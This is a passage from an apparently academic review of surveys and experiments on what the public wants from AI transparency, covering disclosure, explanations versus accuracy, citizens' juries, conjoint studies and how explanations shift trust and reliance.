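These readers selected themselves. The Journalist's Resource notes that several of the organisations recruited people through boxes and pop-ups on their websites, and people who stop to fill in a survey about AI in journalism probably care about it more than most. The University of Minnesota's *As newsrooms look to innovate with AI, Americans remain skeptical and distrusting* reports a much lower figure. About half of its respondents called AI labels essential even when journalists check the content. But calling a label essential is stronger than wanting one, so part of the gap may come from the wording.

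In the British survey from late 2024, 3,513 people from a randomly recruited panel said what would make them more comfortable with AI, choosing as many answers as they liked. 72% chose laws and regulation, up from 62% two years earlier, 65% chose a procedure for appealing against AI decisions, and 61% chose information about how AI systems had made decisions about them. When asked to weigh explanations against accuracy, 62% wanted an explanation every time and 8% thought accuracy was more important.

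The 61% figure doesn't show what people want to know about how AI reaches its results. Someone could choose that answer while hoping for a plain description, the reasons for a refusal or an account of the model's computations. The survey also found that people valued the chance to appeal slightly more than the information.

### One survey about both disclosure and explanation

A more recent American survey had separate questions on disclosure and explanation. Consumer Reports' *Artificial Intelligence in Financial Services 2025 Survey* (2026) questioned 4,073 adults in September and October 2025. Of these, 92% agreed that they wanted companies to tell them if AI was involved in the financial services they used (74% strongly and 18% somewhat).

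The survey then asked people to imagine that a lender had refused them a loan, and to choose the kinds of information they would want. They answered once for a decision made with AI and once for a decision made by people alone, in random order, and could select several answers.

| Information wanted after a refusal | Decision made with AI | Decision made by people |
|---|---|---|
| All the factors and how much each mattered | 63% | 61% |
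| A more specific reason, such as three late payments | 49% | 50% |
| What to do differently next time | 48% | 50% |
| Why each factor counts as a risk | 43% | 39% |
| The specific data or rules | 42% | 39% |
| A basic reason, such as too much debt | 35% | 37% |
| Only the decision | 5% | 6% |

The 92% and the 63% come from questions with different formats, so they don't show that more people want disclosure than explanation. People tend to agree with a reasonable statement when it stands alone, whereas in a list they have to notice each item and decide to tick it. If Consumer Reports had asked whether people agreed that lenders should give reasons for refusing a loan, the figure might well have been above 90% too.

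The two columns, by contrast, can be compared fairly, and they differ by no more than four percentage points in any row. People want reasons for a refusal whether a model or a loan officer made the decision. This fits Vredenburgh's right to explanation, which applies to any institution, better than the idea that AI creates a special demand for explanations. Few of them can be thinking of computations inside a model, since they want much the same reasons from a loan officer, who has no such computations.

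The most popular choice, wanted by 63% of these respondents, was to be told every factor and its weight. US lenders have to give only the principal reasons for a refusal. A lender that uses a simple scoring formula could list every factor and weight on a page. One that uses a complex model would need XAI methods to estimate the weights, and the estimates could be wrong. An accurate answer might therefore require a mechanistic explanation, even though respondents aren't asking for one here.

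About half of respondents wanted to know what to do differently next time, which is what a counterfactual explanation is meant to provide. This offers some encouragement to researchers who favour counterfactuals, though more people chose the full list of factors. Respondents could choose both, and they were not told that a full list might be long or hard to understand.

Explanations were less popular when the survey offered other kinds of protection. It asked what would make people more comfortable with AI agents, systems that can make financial decisions for customers without asking each time. While 38% chose a clear explanation of the agent's decisions, more people chose being able to reach a human who could stop the agent (47%), approving each action beforehand (45%) and full reimbursement for mistakes (44%). If an AI system made an error that affected them, 48% would want a human to review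 the decision and 47% would want a detailed explanation of what had gone wrong.

### Asking for information and reading it

People give up nothing by saying yes in a poll, and none of these surveys mentioned that a disclosure might take up their time, raise the price of a loan or arrive with a dozen others. The results therefore show that few people object to being told about AI, but not how much anyone would give up for the information.

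After spending a month on the subject, the BritainThinks participants still did not expect to use much of the information they had asked for. They thought that in their daily lives they would look at information about an algorithm only if they had a problem or a concern. However, three of the participants BritainThinks profiles rated their likelihood of looking up more information about an algorithm at four or five out of five at the end of the study. They had just been paid to spend weeks thinking about algorithms, so their answers are a poor guide to what they would do in everyday life.

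In the Austrian study, some people tried to leave the judgement to somebody else. One job-seeker asked the researcher, "Would you have said yes to this system?" Others said they would probably not care even if somebody used a system on them, because they weren't interested or thought their opinion would make no difference. Notices are of limited use to people who expect their objections to be ignored.

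People can reasonably want access to information they hope never to need, even if they don't seek it out. Most people don't read their local hospital's complaints procedure, but they would still object if the hospital had none. A BritainThinks participant said that people don't read everything, but that the information should be there in case they have grounds to complain. On this view, a public body can't justify withholding information by pointing out that few people have asked for it.

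Still, people who read about an AI system only when something has gone wrong cannot monitor it on the public's behalf. A borrower may discover that a lender used the wrong income figure, but she is unlikely to discover that its model treats a whole group of applicants badly, so someone else has to check for that.

Supporters of interpretability research expect experts to examine AI on the public's behalf, and there is some evidence that people want this. In the British survey, more than 75% thought it very important for the government or independent regulators to have a set of safety powers that included getting safety information from developers. In the American survey, 50% wanted financial companies to let independent organisations test their systems for bias, and 51% said that independent audits would increase their trust. Support for independent testing was 64% among university graduates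 and 37% among people with no college education. The survey did not record reasons for this difference, but some people may distrust experts, and others may not know what such a test involves.

People can want an independent test without caring whether the tester studies a model's outputs or its internals. None of these polls asked respondents whether they want anyone to examine the computations inside a model, or what trade-offs they would accept for it.

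## What people choose when transparency competes with accuracy

Some researchers have tested whether people still want explanations from an AI system if it makes more mistakes as a result. Their studies measure preferences, so they can't settle the philosophical claim that accuracy is all organisations owe people.

### Rating explanations and giving them up

*Public attitudes value interpretability but prioritize accuracy in Artificial Intelligence* (Nussberger, Luo and colleagues, 2022) reports seven studies with 2,475 people in the United States and Britain. In most of them, an AI counted as explainable if someone could explain its decision in non-technical terms. A plain description or a decision explanation would meet that definition, so a mechanistic explanation would not be needed.

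In the first three studies, people rated how important it was for an AI to be explainable, even if it performed accurately. On a scale from 1 to 5, representative samples of 258 Americans and 246 Britons both averaged about 3.7. Ratings depended heavily on what the AI was used for. Among 170 other Americans, the median was 5 for an AI that reviews parole cases and 2 for one that organises photographs. Whether the AI took the decision itself or only advised a person made no significant difference.

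The researchers then presented a scenario in which an AI decided who got a flu vaccine, and varied whether the stakes and the vaccine supply were high or low. The 84 participants thought explanations mattered more when the stakes were high and when the vaccine was scarce. In another study, 261 Americans rated how important explanations were for four models that were right 60%, 70%, 80% or 90% of the time. Explanations seemed slightly less important for the more accurate models, but the average rating never fell below 3.72.

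The last two studies made participants choose by moving a slider between an AI that was "completely accurate" but "not at all explainable" and one that was completely explainable but not at all accurate. On average, participants in both studies (112 in the smaller, 1,344 in the larger) favoured accuracy, and did so more strongly when stakes were high or resources scarce. People were thus most willing to give up explanations in the situations where they had rated them most important. These findings are compatible, because high stakes make both a mistake and an unexplained decision worse.

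The preference was modest, however. In the larger study, the average answer was only about a quarter of a standard deviation (the usual measure of how widely answers spread) from the middle of the slider, so many people probably preferred explanations. The effect of high stakes was much smaller, at 0.06 of a standard deviation.

The slider is also a crude measure. Almost everyone has a reason to avoid the end with no accuracy, because an AI that is never right is useless however well it is explained. Someone who would accept two extra mistakes in a hundred for a good explanation should still put the slider close to full accuracy. The instructions defined accuracy by how few mistakes the AI makes but did not mention what can go wrong when nobody understands a decision. Nussberger and colleagues acknowledge that this definition may have inflated the value people placed on accuracy. Even though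 all of this favoured accuracy, the average setting was surprisingly close to the middle.

### Two citizens' juries

A citizens' jury gives people more time to think about such a choice and more realistic options. *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making* (van der Veer, Riste and colleagues, 2021) reports on two juries that met in Manchester and Coventry in February 2019. Each had 18 members, chosen to resemble England's population, who received £500 for five days of hearing witnesses, discussing and voting.

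The jurors compared three systems. System A was an expert system, a program that follows rules written by people. It was less accurate than a human expert, but anyone could trace its full reasoning. System B was a random forest, which combines the results of many decision trees. It was as accurate as human experts, and people could learn which facts affected its results but not how. System C used deep learning and was more accurate than human experts, but it gave no explanation.

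| Case | System A: full explanation | System B: partial explanation | System C: no explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosing a stroke | 0 (0%) | 5 (14%) | 31 (86%) |
| Matching kidneys to patients | 1 (3%) | 2 (6%) | 33 (92%) |
| Selecting job applicants | 7 (19%) | 20 (56%) | 9 (25%) |
| Dealing with offenders | 15 (42%) | 13 (36%) | 8 (22%) |

In the medical cases, jurors thought accuracy would save lives and avoid wasting kidneys. One pointed out that stroke patients don't usually ask how the doctor made the diagnosis. Another compared getting a kidney to winning the lottery, where you need to know that you have won but not what order the balls came out in.

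Many jurors cared less about accuracy in hiring because they doubted that there was a single best person for a job. They also thought feedback could help a rejected candidate do better next time. In the criminal justice case, they hoped an explanation would show offenders what to change and give them something to discuss with the police. Some jurors doubted that an AI could predict reoffending at all. The jurors also worried more about biased data outside medicine, and thought explanations would help people find and challenge the bias.

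Jurors' choices differed greatly between the medical cases and the others, but so did the kinds of witness they heard. Witnesses in the medical cases included a patient waiting for a kidney and a support worker from a stroke charity, while those in the other cases were people who would use the systems, such as recruitment agency staff. The recruitment result is especially uncertain because 14 of the 18 jurors in Coventry chose System B, while those in Manchester split evenly between the three systems.

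van der Veer and colleagues conclude that a law entitling people to an explanation in every case may not match what citizens want or what is best for them. The votes are good evidence that preferences depend on the setting. They are weaker evidence against a general right, because a right also protects people who are outvoted. Even in the kidney case, 13 of the 36 jurors thought it at least fairly important for the patient to get an explanation.

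### How a conjoint experiment weighs a feature

The juries' systems became less explainable as they became more accurate, so we can't tell from the votes how much each feature mattered on its own. A conjoint experiment separates the features by varying them at random.

Suppose 1,000 people each choose between two systems for awarding housing benefit. A computer decides at random whether each system is right 80% or 90% of the time, and whether applicants get an explanation. People see 2,000 systems in all, so each of the four combinations appears about 500 times. The invented results might look like this:

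| Accuracy | Explanation | Times shown | Times chosen | Share chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | Yes | 500 | 350 | 70% |
| 90% | No | 500 | 275 | 55% |
| 80% | Yes | 500 | 225 | 45% |
| 80% | No | 500 | 150 | 30% |

The average marginal component effect (AMCE) of a feature is the average change in the chance that people choose a system when that feature changes and the others vary as before. For the explanation, it is the average of the gain among the more accurate systems and the gain among the less accurate ones:

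$$\text{AMCE}_{\text{explanation}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[(0.70-0.55)+(0.45-0.30)\right] = 0.15$$

$$\text{AMCE}_{\text{accuracy}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[(0.70-0.45)+(0.55-0.30)\right] = 0.25$$

An explanation makes people 15 percentage points more likely to choose a system, and ten more points of accuracy make them 25 points more likely. If every point of accuracy counts equally, an explanation is worth about six points of accuracy to them.

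The 15 points are an average effect, not the share of people who want an explanation. If half the participants strongly wanted one and the other half disliked the idea just as strongly, the effect would be zero. The result also depends on the options participants were given. If the systems had been right 89% or 90% of the time, accuracy would have seemed hardly to matter.

### Visas and parking permits

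*Citizens' acceptance of artificial intelligence in public services* (Horvath, James and colleagues, 2023) reports a conjoint experiment run with 2,143 UK residents in December 2019. People chose between pairs of systems that helped officials decide on work visas or residents' parking permits. In one version of the parking case, the permit depended on where people lived, and officials had little discretion. In the other, it depended on need and caring responsibilities, and officials had a lot of discretion. The table gives some of the average marginal component effects (AMCEs) in percentage points.

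| Change to the system | Work visas | Parking, by location | Parking, by need |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right 99% of the time instead of 80% | +18 | +15 | +11 |
| No possibility of appeal | −9 | −11 | −12 |
| No information about how the algorithm works | −3 | −5 | −3 |
| Officials make 75% of the decision instead of none | +4 | +3 | +1 |

Accuracy and the right to appeal both mattered much more than information about the algorithm. For permits based on need, losing the right to appeal put people off about as much as a fall in accuracy from 99% to 80%. Horvath and colleagues also asked how fair each system was, and in both parking cases the right to appeal affected perceived fairness about as much as the large difference in accuracy did.

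People may have put a low value on information because of what they were offered. They could request details of the algorithm, which few applicants for a parking permit could use, whereas an appeal could get a wrong decision changed. The experiment therefore shows that people put little value on access to technical details, but it does not show how much they would value the reasons for their own refusal.

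### Burglaries and skin cancer

In *The importance of effectiveness versus transparency and stakeholder involvement in citizens’ perception*, König and colleagues report two conjoint experiments in Germany with more than 3,000 people. Participants chose between two algorithms that predicted burglaries or skin cancer, or rejected both. Effectiveness meant the true positive rate, which is the share of actual burglaries or cancers that an algorithm predicts. Some participants saw rates of 5%, 10% and 15%, and others saw 85%, 90% and 95%.

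Transparency had three levels: only the software company could see how the algorithm worked, the organisation using it could see this too, or independent experts tested it thoroughly. People valued transparency about as much as 4 extra percentage points in the true positive rate when those rates were low, and more than 6 points when they were high.

König and colleagues take this to mean that people will give up transparency for small gains in effectiveness. But 6 points are not obviously small, since the algorithm would miss six more cases for every 100 people who develop skin cancer. If we take the figures literally, people seem willing to accept a serious loss so that someone other than the company can see how the algorithm works.

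Participants probably didn't think of it this way. Those who saw algorithms that caught 5–15% of cases were no more inclined to reject them than those who saw algorithms that caught 85–95%. They seem to have compared the numbers on the screen without having their own standard for a good result. The experiment also left out false alarms, which matter because an algorithm could catch every cancer by sending everyone for a scan.

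Participants valued thorough testing by experts no more than giving the organisation itself some insight into the system. This result is more troubling for anyone who hopes the public will demand independent scrutiny. The two options are very different for accountability, because only the testing involves outsiders. People may have missed the difference or thought the police would check their software well enough. They may also have doubted that "experts who work for the government" were independent.

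### Explanations as good as a doctor's

A Danish experiment seems to contradict the juries. Ploug, Sundby and colleagues (2021), in *Population Preferences for Performance and Explainability of Artificial Intelligence in Health Care*, surveyed 1,027 adults. Each made 12 choices among three medical AI systems, and could reject all three. The researchers estimated how much each of six features contributed to the choices:

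| Feature | Share of total weight |
|---|---|
| Whether the doctor or the system is responsible for the decision | 46.8% |
| How well someone can explain the decision | 27.3% |
| Whether anyone has tested the system for discrimination | 14.8% |
| How well the system performs | 6.6% |
| Whether it diagnoses or plans treatment | 3.0% |
| How severe the diseases are | 1.5% |

Explanations thus carried four times as much weight as performance, whereas the jurors overwhelmingly chose the unexplained system in medicine. The main reason for the difference is probably that the worst system offered in Denmark was as good as a doctor, so nobody had to accept worse care to get an explanation. Ploug and colleagues agree that including worse systems would probably have given performance more weight.

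Their detailed results include a score for each version of a feature, and these scores add up to a system's overall appeal. A system that is significantly better than a doctor but offers no explanation gets 0.267 − 0.836 = −0.569. One that is as good as a doctor but less explainable gets −0.319 − 0.270 = −0.589. These two systems are almost tied, and they roughly correspond to the juries' Systems C and B. If the second system's explanation is as good as a doctor's, its total rises to −0.319 + 1.106 = 0.787, far above both earlier totals.

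The jurors never had that option, because their only fully explained system was less accurate than a human expert. Much of the disagreement between the two studies therefore disappears when similar options are compared. Some remains, because the jurors strongly preferred System C to System B, while the Danish scores suggest a tie. The jurors considered two cases in which better accuracy could clearly save lives, while the Danes considered diagnosis and treatment in general.

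The Danes cared most that the doctor was responsible for the decision. A responsible doctor can answer questions, correct a mistake and face a complaint, so some people may have seen that responsibility as better protection than any explanation of the software. Some jurors raised the same concern when they asked who would be responsible if System C made a fatal mistake.

### Being told and being given reasons

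None of the experiments so far offered people a choice between learning that an organisation uses AI and getting reasons for its decision. In *Population preferences for AI system features across eight different decision-making contexts*, Holm and Ploug (2023) surveyed 643 Danish adults about both in the same way, but without requiring any trade-off. Respondents rated how far they agreed that each of five protections was important to them in eight settings, from medical diagnosis to parking tickets.

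People rated their agreement that each item was important, from 1 (complete agreement) to 5 (complete disagreement). Knowing that AI was involved averaged 1.81 across the eight settings. Having a human who could explain the decision averaged 1.66 and drew slightly stronger agreement in every setting. This gives a little support to those who put reasons before disclosure. But the gap is small, people called almost everything important, and some may have been responding to the mention of a human. Holm and Ploug say that only a study that makes people choose could show what trade-offs they would accept.

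Haim and Yogev (2025), in *What Do People Want From Algorithms?*, tested both disclosure and explanation in a conjoint experiment. Each of the 1,213 American participants judged five proposals for using an algorithm in a government programme, with nine features varied at random. Explaining decisions, giving notice, offering a hearing and involving a human each made the proposals more acceptable.

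Participants also judged fairness and efficiency separately. Accuracy mattered most when they judged efficiency, while the policy area mattered most for fairness and acceptability. Asking only which system people prefer does not separate these judgements. For example, a person might choose the more accurate system because it works better but still think it unfair that nobody will tell her why she lost her benefits.

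### What transparency meant in each study

The studies disagree partly because "transparency" meant something different in each, and so did poor performance.

| Study | What transparency offered | Least accurate option |
|---|---|---|
| Nussberger and colleagues (sliders) | An understanding of how the AI reaches its decision | Not at all accurate |
| van der Veer and colleagues | Reasoning that people can trace, fully or in part | Less accurate than a human expert |
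| Horvath and colleagues | Details of the algorithm on request | Right 80% of the time |
| König and colleagues | Insight for the organisation, or tests by experts | Catches 5% of cases, or 85% in some groups |
| Ploug and colleagues | An explanation like a doctor's | As good as a doctor |

People favored accuracy most when the alternative was a useless or inferior system, and explanations most when they could have a familiar kind of explanation without worse care. No single figure for the value of transparency could therefore apply to all these cases.

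The choice also depends on the setting. I think the jurors' reasons are the best guide to why, as they kept asking what a person could do with an explanation.

A job applicant can use an explanation to improve her next application, but a stroke patient mostly needs the right treatment quickly. *Towards Meaningful Transparency in Civic AI Systems* (2025) includes a link between understanding and the potential for action in its definition of meaningful transparency. The value people put on appeals and hearings fits this view.

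This is still only a plausible reading, because the studies differ in many other ways. A direct test would check whether people value an explanation more when they can also appeal. Horvath and colleagues varied information and appeals independently, so their data could be used for this test, but they examined only whether human involvement changed the effect of other features, and found that it mostly did not.

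The answers also depend on who is asked. *False consensus biases AI against vulnerable stakeholders* (2024) found that people who claim welfare benefits are more averse to AI in the welfare system than people who don't, whatever the balance between speed and accuracy. That study did not test transparency, but it gives a reason not to assume that the general public's preferences match those of claimants. Most participants in the visa experiment were likewise choosing a procedure for other people. König and colleagues also caution that people harmed by an algorithm may care more about transparency than the participants in their study did.

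### Does an explanation cost accuracy?

The slider and jury studies both presented accuracy and explainability as a trade-off. The conjoint experiments varied the features separately, so some of their systems had both. A finding that people would give up explanations for accuracy doesn't show that they have to, but readers can easily confuse the two.

People may often not have to choose between transparency and accuracy. Van der Veer and colleagues note that relatively simple models sometimes match complex ones in accuracy in healthcare. If Cynthia Rudin is right about structured data, the same is true for many decisions about permits, loans and reoffending, which rely on facts such as income, age and previous convictions. Transparency and accuracy are more likely to conflict when a system has to interpret scans or free text, where a short list of rules is a poor substitute for a large model.

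Organisations can also exaggerate how complex their systems are. Nussberger and colleagues describe a case where administrators got Covid-19 vaccines before frontline healthcare workers. The officials responsible blamed a "very complex algorithm", but it was a fairly simple formula that people had written by hand. Anyone who accepted that account would have gone without an explanation and gained no accuracy from doing so.

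If an organisation says that explaining its decisions would mean making more mistakes, it should have to show this by testing a simple model on the same cases. Van der Veer and colleagues suggest that developers of medical systems could run a simple model alongside a complex one and show users both results. If the two agree, the simple model offers a possible reason for the decision, though not necessarily the one the complex model used. If they disagree, a doctor knows that the case needs a closer look.

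Even a real gain in accuracy can come with a hidden risk. Nussberger and colleagues borrow the legal scholar Jonathan Zittrain's term "intellectual debt" for answers that people use without understanding why they work. A drug with an unknown mechanism may be safe alone but dangerous when combined with another. Similarly, a hospital might use one AI system to diagnose patients and another to decide who gets a scarce treatment, and the combination could produce mistakes that tests of each system alone would miss. People used the sliders to weigh accuracy without being told about this risk.

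### Explaining a model without replacing it

No participant in these studies could choose a mechanistic explanation of a modern language model. The juries' System A came closest, since people could follow its reasoning from start to end, but that was possible because people had written its rules. The expert tests in the German study could have included examining a model's internals, but participants were not told that they would.

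The trade-off would also be different for interpretability research. The jurors could get a full explanation only by choosing a different, less accurate system. Interpretability researchers usually study an existing model, and their work need not make it less accurate. The work requires money, time and access to the model, and the result may be incomplete or wrong.

A useful experiment would therefore keep the model the same and vary the safeguards offered with it. People could choose between an independent examination of the model's internals, more extensive tests of its outputs, an explanation of the decision in their own case, and a right of appeal, each with a price or a delay. The researchers would also have to tell them how often such an examination finds faults that ordinary tests miss, so that they could judge what it is worth.

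## How explanations and disclosures change trust and understanding

In the choice experiments, people picked between imagined systems. Other researchers give people an explanation or a notice and measure the effect. Most measure trust, since governments and companies often hope that transparency will make people trust their systems more, though more trust is an improvement only if the system is trustworthy.

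### Trust and warranted trust

People trust a system when they expect it not to fail them in a situation where something is at stake. Their trust is warranted if the system is trustworthy and they have good evidence that it is. Trust differs from warranted trust much as perceived legitimacy differs from justified legitimacy. An explanation that increases people's trust in a faulty system has failed, even if they like the explanation. Disclosure may have worked even when it lowers trust, for example if it makes people more careful with a tool that often errs.

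Suppose software recommends whether to approve or refuse each of 100 benefits claims, and an officer accepts or overrules each recommendation. A persuasive explanation might lead her to accept nearly every recommendation, while an informative one might help her tell which are right.

| Explanation | Right suggestions she accepts | Wrong suggestions she accepts | Correct decisions, if 80 suggestions are right | Correct decisions, if 40 are right |
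|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75% | 50% | 70 | 60 |
| Persuasive | 90% | 90% | 74 | 42 |
| Informative | 80% | 20% | 80 | 80 |

With the better system and no explanation, she accepts 60 of the 80 right suggestions and overrules 10 of the 20 wrong ones, so 70 of her decisions are correct. The persuasive explanation raises this to 74, although she accepts 18 of the 20 wrong suggestions. With the worse system, the same explanation cuts her correct decisions from 60 to 42. The informative explanation improves her decisions with both systems, but she accepts fewer suggestions than with no explanation, and a questionnaire might record that as a loss of trust.

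Researchers can tell these explanations apart only if they include some wrong suggestions and count how often people accept them, but many transparency experiments only ask people how they feel about the system.

### Reasons with and without content

The largest experiment on reasons is a German study, *Bridging the Human-Automation Fairness Gap* (Henning and Langenbach, 2024), in which 4,250 people read letters from public authorities about a refugee's request to move, a nursery place and a university application. In the nursery case, the authority tells a mother that it has no place for her child in a bilingual nursery. Some participants read only that. Others also read that the authority had followed the "applicable regulations", or read the rule it had applied. Two further versions added a detail about the mother's own case, either that the nurseries she had chosen were full or that she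 might have got a place further from home.

Half the letters carried an official's signature, and the rest said the decision was fully automated. Participants rated the fairness of each decision and of the applicant's treatment on seven-point scales. The table shows how much each kind of reason raised the average of the two ratings, compared with a letter that gave no reason.

| Reason in the letter | Decision by an official | Automated decision |
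|---|---|---|
| "Applicable regulations" | +0.39 | +0.30 |
| The rule | +0.34 | +0.48 |
| The rule, and what could have changed the result | +0.74 | +1.10 |
| The rule, and why it led to this result | +0.82 | +1.22 |

Individual reasons raised ratings the most, and did so more for automated decisions than for human ones. Without reasons, participants rated automated decisions 0.58 points lower than human decisions, but individual reasons reduced the gap to about 0.2 points. Henning and Langenbach note that German law sometimes lets authorities omit reasons when a decision is automated, although reasons made more difference for automated decisions in their experiment.

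The first row of the table is less encouraging. Authorities must always follow the applicable regulations, so the mother learns nothing from the sentence. Henning and Langenbach call it a placebo, but it still made the decision seem fairer. When an official decided the university application, the placebo made the decision seem about as fair as individual reasons did. Participants also could not check whether any of the reasons were true. A false reason might have pleased them just as much, though the experiment did not test one.

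In a Dutch study, the content of an explanation mattered even less. *Explanations Increase Citizen Trust in Police Algorithmic Recommender Systems* (2025) reports two experiments with a mock version of a system that the police use to make recommendations to citizens. The first, with 717 people, compared an explanation of the procedure, an explanation of the rationale, and both together. The second, with 1,005 people, tested specific instructions for getting the result a person wanted. All forms of explanation increased trust and made people more likely to follow the recommendation. The study suggests that people may be responding to the effort the government makes to explain, whatever the explanation contains. If so, explanations could increase trust in bad recommendations as easily as in good ones.

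Non-technical explanations seem to work in a similar way, though less strongly. Boulu-Reshef and Louafi (2026) surveyed representative samples in France, Germany and Italy for *Explaining Algorithms*, which covered six systems in fields such as finance, health and employment. Some respondents read a neutral description of a system, and others also read a non-technical explanation. The explanation made people modestly more willing to let the system decide. Most of the gain came from people liking the systems better, and less came from changes in what they believed about them. Worries about privacy remained. This kind of analysis cannot prove which change caused which, but the pattern looks more like persuasion than learning.

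### Access to an algorithm and an explanation of it

In *Explaining Why the Computer Says No*, Grimmelikhuijsen (2023) compared how trust is affected when a government publishes an algorithm for anyone to inspect (access) and when it explains what the algorithm did (explanation). He tested both in a scenario about a refused visa application, where officials have little discretion, and one about suspected welfare fraud, where they have a lot. Explanation had a stronger effect than access, and some of the added trust extended to the official who used the algorithm. But the effects were not consistent across the two scenarios.

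FORRT's *Explaining Why the Computer Says No*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists one replication of the study, by Fang and colleagues in 2025, with mixed results. The replication confirmed that explanations increase trust but found that access matters too. The results may differ because people in different countries expect different things of their governments, or because the effect of access is too unstable for two studies to establish.

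Neither result is a reason to keep an algorithm secret. Even if access to the algorithm does little to increase a visa applicant's trust, a journalist with access could test it on a thousand invented applicants, and her findings could give everyone else good reason to change their opinion of it.

### Why more information about a grade lowered trust

Explanations may matter most to people who have just received bad news. Kizilcec (2016) got the idea for *How Much Information?* from a university class in which some teaching assistants marked more harshly than others. Students were relieved to hear that the instructor would correct for this statistically, but they were upset again when they saw their original and corrected grades side by side.

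Kizilcec tested the idea on 103 people in an online course who had marked one another's essays. An algorithm adjusted each grade to correct for harsh, lenient or unreliable markers. One group saw only the final grade. A second group also read that the system had corrected for bias with an "expectation maximization algorithm with a prior for class grades". A third group got that explanation along with the original grades and the adjustments. Participants had also graded themselves, so he could tell who had expected a better result. The table shows average trust on a scale from 0 to 6.

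| Information | Grade lower than expected | Grade about as expected |
|---|---|---|
| Final grade only | 3.02 | 4.18 |
| Explanation of the adjustment | 3.72 | 3.70 |
| Explanation, original grades and adjustments | 2.77 | 3.89 |

Disappointed learners trusted the system as much as the others did when they saw only the explanation. When they also saw the original grades, they again trusted it less than the others. Kizilcec concludes that designers should aim for "not too little and not too much" transparency.

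The data don't support such a general conclusion. The study divided 103 people into six groups, and the gap closed partly because trust was lower among learners whose grades matched their expectations (3.70 instead of 4.18). Kizilcec found that transparency had no effect on those learners, so the drop may be due to chance. With groups this small, chance could also explain part of the rise in trust among disappointed learners.

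It is also unclear whether the short explanation gave people better grounds for trust. Probably few of them knew what an expectation maximization algorithm is, but they learned that somebody had tried to make the grades fair, which was true and relevant. The method deserved some trust, because earlier research had found that such adjustments made peer grades about 30% more accurate. But only the original grades could help a learner notice, for example, that one classmate had given her a far lower mark than the rest.

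Kizilcec suggests that the extra figures confused people or drew their attention back to the disappointing result. Learners who saw the figures rated their understanding lower than those who read only the explanation, which supports confusion as a cause. Some of them may also have found a real reason to doubt their grade. Kizilcec measured understanding only by asking people how well they understood, then averaged the answer into the trust score, so the results can't distinguish such doubt from confusion.

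### What people learn from an explanation

In *Explanations as mechanisms for supporting algorithmic transparency*, Rader, Cotter and Cho (2018) compared four ways of explaining Facebook's News Feed, which selects and orders the posts each user sees. They called these "what", "how", "why" and "objective" explanations. According to notes on the study at jzhao.xyz, a "how" explanation covers the system's reasoning and data, while a "why" explanation justifies the system without showing how it works.

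All four explanations made participants more aware of how the News Feed works. They also helped people judge whether it was biased and whether they could control what they saw. Rader and colleagues found the explanations less useful for judging whether the results were correct or whether the system behaved sensibly and consistently. This makes sense, because a general account of how Facebook ranks posts doesn't show users which posts they missed.

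Eslami and colleagues (2015) built a tool that showed people their Facebook News Feed next to a version the algorithm had not filtered. Participants had often assumed their friends were responsible for missing posts that the algorithm had left out. They were most upset about missing posts by close friends and family. By the end of the study they were mostly satisfied with their feeds, and two to six months later most were about as satisfied as before they knew about the algorithm. They also used Facebook more actively and felt more in control.

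Learning about the algorithm made little difference to people's satisfaction, but they stopped blaming their friends for its choices. A survey that measured only satisfaction would have missed this change. However, these people had been shown which posts were missing, which a line of text saying that Facebook uses an algorithm to select posts would not have done.

In these studies, the information came from researchers who had no reason to make Facebook look good, but companies usually write their own explanations. In 2017 Facebook introduced a button that told users why they were seeing an advertisement. Privacy International's *Investigating Ad Transparency Mechanisms in Social Media* describes how researchers tested the button by running their own advertising campaigns, so that they knew whom each advertisement was aimed at. They found that the explanations were often incomplete and sometimes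 misleading, which made them poor grounds for trusting Facebook more.

### Noticing wrong suggestions

Buijsman concedes that common kinds of explanation have done little to improve how people rely on AI, and studies that include wrong suggestions help to show why. In *Will Algorithms Blind People?* (2020), Janssen, Hartog and colleagues compared decision-makers who had help from fixed rules or from machine learning. The algorithms helped them make more correct decisions overall. Explainable AI combined with experience seemed to help people detect incorrect suggestions, but even experienced people missed some. Janssen and colleagues conclude that being able to understand and trace a decision is not enough to prevent mistakes.

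Explanations can even lead people to trust an AI too much and accept its wrong suggestions, according to earlier research cited by Rosenberger, Kuhlemann and colleagues (2025) in *The Impact of Transparency in AI Systems on Users' Data-Sharing Intentions*. People also often have their own opinion before they see the AI's. Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen (2023), in *'Just like I thought'*, found that police officers followed AI recommendations that confirmed what they already thought. Such officers may reject some bad advice, but also good advice that would have corrected their bias.

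Whether an explanation helps someone catch a mistake probably depends on what they already know. Suppose a lender's system recommends refusing a loan because of three late payments. An employee who sees only the application has no reason to doubt this, but the borrower may know that she has never paid late, so the explanation would show her that something is wrong. Experience helped in Janssen's experiment, perhaps because it gave people something to check the suggestions against. If this is right, explanations would often help the person affected by a decision more than the official who makes it, at least when the mistake concerns facts about that person's life.

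### Showing people the mechanism

Experiments seldom give laypeople a complete mechanistic explanation, but they can when the algorithm is simple. In *The Effect of Interpretable Artificial Intelligence on Repeated Managerial Decision-Making under Uncertainty* (Altintas, Seidmann and colleagues, 2024), 609 Americans ran an imaginary bread shop and decided each day how many loaves to order. For 30 rounds, most of them got a recommendation from an algorithm, which they could follow or ignore. Some learned why the algorithm made its recommendations, some saw step by step how it calculated them, and some got both. Another group could compare the algorithm's total profit with their own as they went along.

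| Information | Recommendations people followed | Trust afterwards (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|
| General information about AI | 45.2% | 4.09 |
| Why the algorithm makes its recommendations | 46.5% | 4.19 |
| How it calculates them | 39.9% | 3.93 |
| Both explanations | 35.7% | 4.33 |
| Running total of its profit | 48.2% | 4.84 |

People who got both explanations followed the algorithm significantly less than people who got only general information. The drop for those who saw only the calculation was marginally significant (p = 0.074). Altintas and colleagues think people who could follow the calculation came to believe they could do better themselves. Most were wrong, since only 52 of the 609 participants earned more than the algorithm, and participants would have earned about 10% more on average by always following it.

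In a field experiment at a retail company, DeStefano and colleagues found that staff followed a neural network they could not interpret more often than they followed an older system based on simple averages. So an accurate explanation of how a good system works can make people rely on it less than they should.

People who got both explanations followed the algorithm least, yet they reported slightly more trust than people who got only general information. Researchers could therefore have judged the explanations a success or a failure, depending on whether they had only the questionnaire or only the ordering data.

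People who could see a running total of the algorithm's profit trusted it most. They also had the best reason to, because they would have seen poor results if the algorithm were bad. But the researchers recruited this group four months after the others, so this comparison is less reliable than the rest. Many decisions about people can't be tracked this way. For example, nobody finds out whether a refused borrower would have repaid.

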